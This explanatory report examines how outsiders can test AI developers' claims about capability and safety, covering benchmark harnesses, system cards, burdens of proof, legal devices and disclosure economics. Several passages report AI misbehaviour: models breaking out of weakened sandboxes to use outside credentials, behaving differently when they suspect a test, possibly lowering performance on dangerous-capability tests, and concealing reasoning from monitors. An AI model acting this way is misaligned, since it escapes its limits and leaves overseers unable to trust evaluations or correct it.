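# How to test claims about AI safety and capability when the claimant holds the evidence

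## What is claimed, and who holds the evidence

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems claim, for example, that a model can solve research mathematics, that it cannot help anyone design a new biological weapon, or that it will not deceive its users. Outsiders find most of these claims hard to check because the developer has the model, writes many of the tests, keeps the test records and decides what to publish. Methods for testing such claims come from computer science, law, statistics, economics and the auditing of older industries.

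*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage and colleagues, was an early call for AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around a manufacturer, rather than its publicity about safety. For AI, they proposed institutional mechanisms such as outside audits and bounties for finding flaws, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as precise measurement of computing power. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

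The claimant is the party whose claim is being tested, usually the developer. Outside evaluators test models or review the developer's own work. They include nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, and SecureBio, which tests what AI systems know about biology, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Regulators can compel disclosure where a law gives them the power, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found no law that required developers to accept outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act only recommends it. The public, including customers and investors, mostly reads summaries.

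### From the model to the headline

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. The tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal as well as the moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported that people can solve every game. Outsiders are well placed to check OpenAI's claim because OpenAI neither wrote the test nor computed the official score, though the 99% still needs a good deal of explanation.

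OpenAI controls the model. An outsider tests whatever version the developer supplies, and customers may later get a different one. This happened with Claude Mythos 5.2, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic released in November 2026. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger version is the cautious choice when the claim is that the model falls short of some danger level. Testing a weaker version could understate the danger, and that could happen just as innocently.

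ARC Prize controls the test. It keeps the games behind its official scores "semi-private", which makes them close to a held-out test, one whose questions and answers the claimant has not seen. They are not fully held out because a model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive the questions there. A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows why this precaution is useful. Anthropic had stated that the only data it used from an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, to train the model was the public training set. In fact it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test set. The error need not have been deliberate, and it did not affect the scores on the semi-private set, which was not in the training data.

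A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test. ARC Prize ran Astra in two of them. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also retains its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, in a run that cost about $19,000. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

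OpenAI had argued for this kind of set-up before the launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it said it had been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the scores improved after it turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The choice of harness is part of elicitation, the prompting, tools, training and compute that testers use to get the best performance from a model. ARC Prize regards both harnesses as legitimate. The Standard harness compares companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

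Another kind of evidence is the log, the record of what the model did. ARC Prize has Astra's moves and notes, and was able to describe the algebraic shorthand the model used to track each game. It cannot see the reasoning state that the Provider Adapter preserves, so its view is most restricted in the run with the higher score.

A single reported score is a selection from several possible results. ARC Prize ran one model on one test with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, and got twelve results ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. It published all twelve with their costs. OpenAI's launch page reported one score, 99%, which is consistent only with the Provider Adapter results.

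Developers also publish a longer report, called a system card, with each major model to describe their tests and results. NPR found that these cards often give little detail on how the developer reached its numbers. The cards can also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's card on 22 September saying it had updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and had put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This is good practice, but two readers who quote the same card a month apart may be quoting results from different tests.

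Press coverage of the result left out the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounted that the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The like-for-like figures, 62.7% against 7.8%, still show a very large advance, but a smaller one than was reported.

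For many safety claims, the developer holds every link of this chain. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that had been deliberately weakened. Most scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

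Telling these apart requires the logs and access to the model's internals. Anthropic published one such measurement. In 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, its own pipeline linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The LessWrong author cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour. Outsiders cannot make that estimate without the transcripts. Three outside bodies, including METR and the UK institute, tested the model before release, which helps, but the public still does not have the transcripts.

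### Five forms of claim

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

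How much a measurement supports a claim depends on the claim's logical form. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains an example of each main form.

| Form | Example from the Opus 5.5 card | What would establish it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do X | Equals or beats earlier models on the company's cyber tests | One genuine demonstration | Little: a failure may only mean poor elicitation |
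| It cannot do X | Lacks the capability tied to making novel chemical or biological weapons | No number of failed attempts alone | One success |
| It will not do X | Catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour is a low risk | No number of good runs alone | One bad run, or too many if the claim is about a rate |
| Our safeguard works | Cyber safeguards about as robust as an earlier model's | Determined attacks on the whole system | A bypass that works |
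| We followed our policy | Risk testing as its Responsible Scaling Policy lays down | Records of tests and decisions | Proof of a skipped step |

Claims that a model can do something are the easiest to settle, especially when the developer can hand over what the model produced. Anthropic says that a team of 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of its Mythos 5.2 model, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They took 30 hours, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anyone with the file and the Lean software can check such a proof without trusting Anthropic. But the evidence for how long the work took and how much staff helped is in the company's logs. One success also doesn't establish how often the model would succeed again.

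The claim that a model "cannot do X" covers every prompt, tool and budget, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed under the conditions tested. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example. A model may also fail because it is holding back. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged models could lower their performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on human instruction or by their own choice.

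The claim that a model "will not do X" covers every situation the model might meet. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* that no one can put a model in every possible environment, so developers rely on proxies, meaning tests and observations in narrower settings. Real incidents can count for more than many tests that found no problems. After its models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. To support a claim about all cases, a developer also needs an argument, for instance that the model lacks some necessary skill or that monitors would catch the attempt. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, presented with its evidence.

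Examples still change the odds that a claim is true, by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 card that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers would report this 95% of the time for a strong safeguard, and 60% of the time for a weak one because they ran out of time. The ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a reader who began at even odds should move to 61%. If a longer search would cut the 60% to 5%, the ratio is 19 and the same reader should move to 95%. The sentence in the card would be the same in both cases, but its value as evidence depends on how hard the testers looked, which the developer knows best.

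A safeguard claim is about a whole system. Fable 5.2, for example, combines a model with classifiers that block risky requests and pass them to an older model. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version and said the protection was as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

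Policy claims are about an organisation, and two true statements about the same policy can seem to conflict. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of its AI research. On Mowshowitz's account, the company stated at the launch of Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe internal use of the model had doubled that pace. The estimate he cites was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits gave 2 or more. One day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares, to say that it had met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy applies where the company will "observe or expect" such acceleration, and Anthropic cited what it expected from future models. Investors who read the filing would have reached a different conclusion from engineers who read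 only the system card.

### Reasons to shade a claim

Customers and investors pay for capability, so developers have an obvious reason to overstate it, and they seldom need a false number to do so. On Anthropic's internal test of 1,829 already published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The improvement can accurately be described as 8.3 percentage points, 10.2% more flaws found, or 44% fewer missed. Anthropic called Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for finding vulnerabilities but, as Mediasat noted, said in a footnote that it was roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on the company's other evaluations.

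Claimants have reason to understate a result when a high one would trigger burdensome duties or invite blame. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay under the doubling threshold. This is speculation, although the stronger early version is consistent with it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also recalled a letter in which the company told Congress that break-ins by Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

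A developer can even gain from overstating danger, because a dangerous model is a powerful one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, and thereby claimed that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. This warning could also serve as an advertisement, or as an argument for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But OpenAI also had to strengthen its protections, which is a reason not to overstate the danger. A developer's motive to overstate is a reason to check its claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

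Claims of danger also come from developers' employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning from human monitors. The employees make the claim, but their employers hold the transcripts that could confirm or refute it.

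### When secrecy is justified

Some of this evidence should stay private. Attackers can learn from test results on biological weapons or software exploits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for withholding some material, and also says that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. Other evidence contains personal data. OpenAI tests models on real conversations with identifying details removed, and it could hardly publish them in bulk. Held-out test questions also need protection, because they no longer work as a held-out test once the answers circulate.

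In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but observe that outsiders who see only public material cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. They propose that independent auditors inspect the private evidence and publish conclusions with a stated level of assurance. Developers still have much influence over the timing, scope and publication of such work. SecureBio, for example, had four business days with Astra before its release. An honest developer and one with something to hide can give the same reasons for keeping evidence private, so outsiders can infer little from a refusal to share it until there is a rule about who has to prove what.

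## Who has to prove what

People who argue about the "burden of proof" for AI often mean different things by it. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example by the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If M is still in doubt at the end, B gets his way even if B never said a word. A has the burden of persuasion, meaning he loses if the evidence leaves the question open.

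A developer that needs approval to release a model is in A's position. If it may release the model unless a regulator shows that the model is dangerous, it is in B's position and can stay quiet.

The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. A party that has this burden in court and brings nothing can lose on that point before a jury considers it. The burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial, while the burden of persuasion stays with the party the law assigned it to. Legal scholars also describe a tactical burden, which no rule assigns. A party has this burden when it must respond to the other side's evidence or expect to lose. For example, a developer would have it after submitting tests in which its safeguards held, if an outside team then got past those safeguards in an afternoon.

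The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before someone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* surveys the views of legal probabilists, who read the ordinary civil standard as a probability above 50%, "clear and convincing evidence" as perhaps 75–80%, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt as something like 95%. Because these standards differ, O. J. Simpson could be acquitted of murder and later lose a civil case over the same killings. Many legal scholars deny that such numbers describe what juries do, but the numbers are useful for working out what a standard ought to be.

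Some scholars doubt that these ideas belong outside the courtroom. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* recounts Hahn and Oaksford's 2007 claim that argumentation scholars had borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. A reader who only wants to know how likely a model is to be safe can revise an estimate as evidence comes in, without a threshold of proof, but a regulator needs one to decide whether to permit a release.

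### How the stakes set the standard

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit B if the model is safe and a net loss L if it is not, and holding it back brings neither. If the probability of harm is p, release is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is positive only when p is below B/(B + L). If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%, so someone has to show that the model is more than 99% likely to be safe before release makes sense. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only when guilt is more than 90% probable.

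How much evidence this takes depends on the decision-maker's prior odds that the model is safe. Those odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, must exceed L/B. The table shows the value that the likelihood ratio must exceed.

| Starting probability that the model is safe | L = 9B (risk limit 10%) | L = 99B (risk limit 1%) | L = 999B (risk limit 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 99 | 999 |
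| 90% | 1 | 11 | 111 |
| 99% | No evidence needed | 1 | About 10 |

The thorough search for jailbreaks in the earlier invented example had a likelihood ratio of 19. With L = 99B, a regulator who starts at even odds moves to 95% and should refuse the release, while one who starts at 90% moves to 99.4% and should allow it. They might accuse each other of misplacing the burden of proof, although they apply the same standard to the same evidence and differ only in their starting point. Regulators could also share a starting point but disagree about L/B. Many disputes about the burden of proof seem to come from one of these differences, and it would help if the parties stated their starting probabilities and their values for L/B.

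Kaplow, an economist of law at Harvard, reached a similar rule for licensing in general in *Burden of Proof* (2012). He imagined a tribunal that has only imperfect evidence to tell harmful applicants from harmless ones. If it becomes slightly stricter, it stops a few more of each. The gain is the number of harmful applicants newly stopped times the net harm each would have done (L). The loss is the number of harmless applicants newly stopped times the benefit each would have produced (B). The tribunal should become stricter until the gain and the loss are equal, at which point the probability that a newly stopped applicant is harmful is B/(B + L).

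A flat 50% rule leaves out the sizes of the harm and the benefit, and Kaplow thought it would be right for a licence only by coincidence. An examiner should want much more assurance about a driver who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary motorist. Kaplow also warned that unease about starting probabilities is no reason to ignore them, since in licensing they can move the right threshold a long way in either direction. His later paper, *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2014), restates burdens of proof as tests on the likelihood ratio, which makes conventional rules easier to compare with optimal ones.

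In this analysis, it does not matter whether the default is permission or prohibition, as long as the decision-maker sees the same evidence under both rules and can put a number on the risk. Requiring the developer to show that the risk is below 1% then allows the same models, exact ties aside, as requiring the regulator to show that it is 1% or more. With AI, both conditions often fail. A regulator with the burden of production may have no evidence to produce because the company holds the logs. And if assessors can say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%, whoever has the burden of persuasion loses.

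### The case for putting the burden on developers

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk and that developers show they stay below it. Their case and similar ones rest on four claims: developers create the risk, they hold the evidence, wrongly allowing a release would do far more harm than wrongly refusing one, and other dangerous industries already work this way. Critics have objected to each claim.

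*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk from AI, relies on the claim that whoever creates a danger bears the burden of proof. Society commonly expects people who run dangerous experiments to show that they keep the risk acceptable. The proposals would therefore forbid AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety.

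Critics reply that a developer should answer only for the risk it adds. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep to existing regulation until people understood the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Measuring marginal risk is sound, because L should not include harm that would happen anyway. Nuclear regulation also compares risk with a baseline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for deaths from reactor accidents, which Wasil and colleagues cite, is 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. But if each developer compares its model with the one a rival released last month, every step can look small while the total risk grows. Casado's position also puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants new regulation, which measuring marginal risk does not require.

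Developers hold the evidence, which is probably the best reason to give them the burden of production. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, took this side in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). It held that whoever releases an AI system should be responsible for proving that it performs as claimed, and that this duty should continue after release. This covers claims about capability as well as safety. NTIA quoted three advocacy groups that did not want to leave the proof to "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users". Somebody still has to judge the evidence, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would require developers to demonstrate safety, but adds that states must build the capacity to evaluate the evidence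 developers submit.

The objection is that producing evidence is expensive. Several organisations told the NTIA that compulsory licensing would protect large companies from competition by start-ups, which cannot afford the same paperwork. The NTIA agreed that the benefits of proof before release have to be weighed against keeping the market easy to enter, and thought it impractical to certify every AI system. The expense is a reason to reserve heavy duties for the systems that could do the most damage, but it doesn't show that anyone else could supply the evidence more cheaply.

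The claim that losses are lopsided is about L/B, the ratio of loss to benefit. As an illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggested limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for economic shock. Under the formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies a loss about 100,000 times the benefit. But they set the limits by kind of harm alone, so a model that speeds up drug discovery would face the same limit as one that writes advertisements. They also didn't specify a period or unit for the limits. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each release, a hundred releases could together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

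Opponents of strict rules are right that refusing or delaying a release can also harm people. In Kaplow's account, the prospect of refusal can also discourage investment before an application, such as research on new drugs. But the comparison changes when the choice is between releasing now and releasing after a test. Suppose a test always tells a safe model from an unsafe one but takes long enough to use up 5% of the benefit. Waiting is better whenever pL, the expected loss avoided, is greater than 0.05(1 − p)B, the expected benefit given up. If L = 99B, waiting is better for any risk above about 0.05%. A model with a 0.5% risk would be worth releasing if nobody could learn more about it, but it is worth holding back for the test. A less reliable test would justify less delay. So would a careless rival about to release something similar, because waiting would then prevent less of the harm.

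The comparison with other industries is the weakest of the four claims. The United States requires evidence that a nuclear reactor design has an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission sorts failures of electronic safety systems by how often they occur each year. Engineers can estimate such rates because they understand the components. Wasil and colleagues themselves say that AI had little comparable evidence in 2024. Research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and there were few formal guarantees for the most advanced systems.

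The proposal asks for a probability, not certainty, so critics are partly mistaken when they call it a ban on the grounds that nobody can prove an AI model safe. A developer may be able to show that a weak model lacks some skill the harm requires, but for a stronger model it has to show that safeguards will hold. The critics do have a point when the limit is 1 in 100,000. If no available evidence can support such a figure, the rule stops every model capable of the harm, including the safe ones. Supporters may think the stakes justify this result, but they should then argue for it as a ban on some models until the science improves.

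### Harms without precedent

Another objection is to the starting probability. Many people think that claims that AI could cause a catastrophe need especially strong evidence, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this view. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote that estimates of the probability of such a risk are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

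In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed a related doubt about forecasts that AI would transform the world. His *Forecasting transformative AI* treats the burden of proof as a starting probability. He suggested that when people find a claim "too wild", they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look unlikely. One such comparison applies to his own estimate of a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Human history may span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, past and future, so the starting probability for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Raising that to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of between about 180 and 18,000.

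For the narrower forecast that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, Karnofsky used a different comparison, based on how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had invested. A report by his own organisation put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 at 8% on this basis. Karnofsky's figure for transformative AI was a little over 10%, and going from 8% to 10% takes a ratio of only about 1.3. The two claims differ, but the size of the burden in each case depended almost entirely on the choice of comparison, so calling a claim extraordinary settles little until people agree on what to compare it with.

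A record without accidents may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Casper and colleagues noted that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up on the tenth, and that engineers discounted warnings partly because of those successes. Even with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster per flight, a shuttle would complete nine safe flights in a row 39% of the time. The likelihood ratio favoring a shuttle that never fails over one that fails 1 time in 10 was therefore only about 2.6.

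Acting on a claim of catastrophe does not require believing it. When L = 99B, a probability of 1% is enough to justify acting. But by the same reasoning, anyone willing to name a large enough loss can justify stopping almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk is therefore more serious than a disagreement about the size of p. If they are right, the formula gives no answer, and the remaining choice is who should lose when the question stays open.

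Casper and colleagues offer a way to postpone part of that choice. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on release, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents, because these produce the missing evidence. In this report's terms, a process rule gives developers a burden of production and leaves the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof to be settled later.

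They anticipate the objection that such rules will lead to harsher ones, and answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. They reply to the objection about cost by noting that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items. A start-up has made no such promises, so this reply works better for rules that apply only to the largest systems. Even so, someone who wants proof of danger before regulating has little reason to oppose rules that would supply it.

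### When a developer says its own model is dangerous

When a developer calls its own model dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra, what it has to prove depends on what it wants others to do in response.

A developer that merely holds a model back owes outsiders very little proof. With L = 99B, a 1% probability that the model is dangerous is reason enough to withhold it, and much of the cost of a mistake is the developer's own lost revenue. But the developer should claim no more than it knows. "We cannot rule out that the model can do this" means that the risk is above the limit, while "The model can do this" is a claim about capability and needs a demonstration.

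The developer owes more proof if it asks rivals to accept new rules or cites the danger to justify keeping evidence from outsiders. Either step burdens people who cannot see the evidence, and like Wigmore's A, the developer wants somebody else to act. The start-ups' fear of a moat applies here too. OpenAI told the NTIA that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, which could be both good policy and good for OpenAI.

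A developer should find it fairly easy to prove that its model is dangerous, since one genuine success is enough. It can repeat the demonstration for a government tester without publishing the exploit. After proving the danger, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks skill. To justify any later release, the developer has to show that the safeguards work.

### What courts do when one side has the evidence

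Courts have long dealt with parties who must prove something while their opponent holds the records, or who face a proof that nobody could complete. Medieval jurists called one such task the *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. To prove that he owned a piece of land, a person had to show that the seller had owned it, and the seller's seller, back to the first owner. Jurists solved this by accepting possession for a fixed number of years instead. Proving that a model cannot do X is a similar task, since there is always another prompt to try. A regulator can likewise define what evidence is enough, and safety cases are one attempt at this.

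A second device, sometimes used by American courts, is to make a party prove facts that are "peculiarly within the knowledge" of that party, even if it is the one being sued. The US Supreme Court considered the limits of this practice in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), in which parents challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son. The administrative judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

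The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that fairness can require an exception when the other side has the facts. She saw no need for one here because federal law already gave parents the right to see the school's records and, if they disagreed with the school, to get an independent evaluation at public expense. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have put the burden on the district, which had the duty to provide a suitable education and was better placed to show that it had done so.

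The case concerns a statute on schooling and does not bind AI regulators, but the majority's reasoning is useful here. The majority left the burden of proof with the weaker party because that party had access to the evidence and the means to get its own. Outside evaluators of AI mostly have no right to either. By that reasoning, the argument for moving the burden to developers is strong while access is poor, and would weaken if outsiders gained a right to the records and the model.

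Courts can also draw an adverse inference, which means treating missing evidence as unfavourable to the party that withheld or destroyed it. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Because the goldsmith did not produce the jewel, the judge told the jury to value it as if it were of the finest quality. Modern American courts are more careful. Under a federal rule in force since 2015, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. It is harder to say how much a reader may infer from a developer's silence when there is no judge and no duty to disclose.

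An adverse inference also doesn't help when nobody created the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down possible dangers, with the example of an engineer whose email to a supervisor about a design flaw harms the company in a later lawsuit. A rule that penalizes companies for damaging documents but doesn't require them to keep any rewards those that never look for dangers. Casper and colleagues propose making developers keep records of risks and safeguards, and letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers.

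The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, combines several of these devices and covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, an injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

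Article 10 requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it eases that burden. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that what remains to be proved is at least likely, but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult even after disclosure. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and it usually has the records to do so.

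This is close to the approach supported by the argument from one-sided evidence. The person with less access only has to make a plausible initial case, and then the company must produce its evidence or accept the consequences. But the directive applies only after harm has occurred, compensating individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't help a researcher who doubts a safety claim before release, or an investor misled by a benchmark score.

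## What selected or withheld evidence is worth

Most people who read claims about AI have no judge to tell them what to infer from missing evidence. They see some results and have to guess at the rest. Economists treat this as a game between a sender, who has evidence, and a receiver, who has to act on it. In selective disclosure, everything the sender shows is true, but the sender chooses what to show. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model costing less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer still has to wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

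### Why silence can reveal everything

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples to customers he will never meet again. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the customers know that the seller knows the number. He cannot lie on the label, but he may leave it blank or write something vague, such as "at least three apples".

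Suppose customers value every unlabelled box at the average, 50 apples. A seller with a full box loses money by leaving it unlabelled, so he writes "100". Customers can then work out that an unlabelled box holds at most 99. The seller with 99 apples now has the best of the unlabelled boxes, so he labels his too, and then the seller with 98 does the same. This continues down to the seller with an empty box, who gains nothing from a label. Customers can therefore infer that an unlabelled box is empty. By the same logic, a label of "at least six apples" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

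Economists call this unravelling. Grossman used it to question laws that force sellers to disclose what they know. If buyers reason this way, even a monopolist cannot mislead them by keeping quiet, and a law against lying is enough.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. He can always show everything, so he hides data only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as the full data would make it. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so with no underestimates to offset them, there can be no overestimates either. The salesman therefore ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer.

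It would usually be a mistake to treat a developer that publishes no results from a safety test as if it had the worst possible results, because the argument for doing so depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the receiver can easily check statements and that the sender gains nothing by lying. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's claim that a model is its safest yet is as hard to check as the doctor's unless it names the test. Another assumption is that disclosure costs the sender nothing. A third is that both sides agree on what counts as good news. With AI they may not, since a high score on a hacking test can attract customers and alarm a regulator.

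The receiver must also know what evidence the sender has. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and called this an extreme form of the idea that buyers can check reports. Outsiders can almost never verify that an AI developer has reported everything it knows.

Grossman also considered sellers who cannot cheaply prove their quality but can offer a warranty against an event everyone can observe, such as a breakdown. Buyers should suspect any seller who offers less than full cover, because a seller with a good product could offer full cover at little expense. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that promised refunds if its model exceeded a stated error rate. It would not work for catastrophes, because a company cannot credibly promise to pay for more damage than it is worth. Grossman's basic model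 also assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure, but AI users can deliberately provoke failures.

### When the evidence may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, even when the release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. He argued that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

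Suppose a reader thinks a developer's safety claim has a 50% chance of being true, thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer has decisive evidence about it, and expects the developer to publish that evidence only if it is favourable. Of 200 such claims, 100 are true, and developers publish proof for 70 of them and say nothing about the other 30. They also say nothing about the 100 false claims, because their evidence is unfavourable or they have none. Only 30 of the 130 claims met with silence are true, so silence should lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 23%.

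The developer is silent 30% of the time if the claim is true and always if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.3. The table shows how the result changes with the chance that evidence exists and with how likely the reader initially thought the claim was.

| Chance that the developer has decisive evidence | Belief after silence, starting from 50% | Belief after silence, starting from 90% |
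|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 86% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 70% | 23% | 73% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

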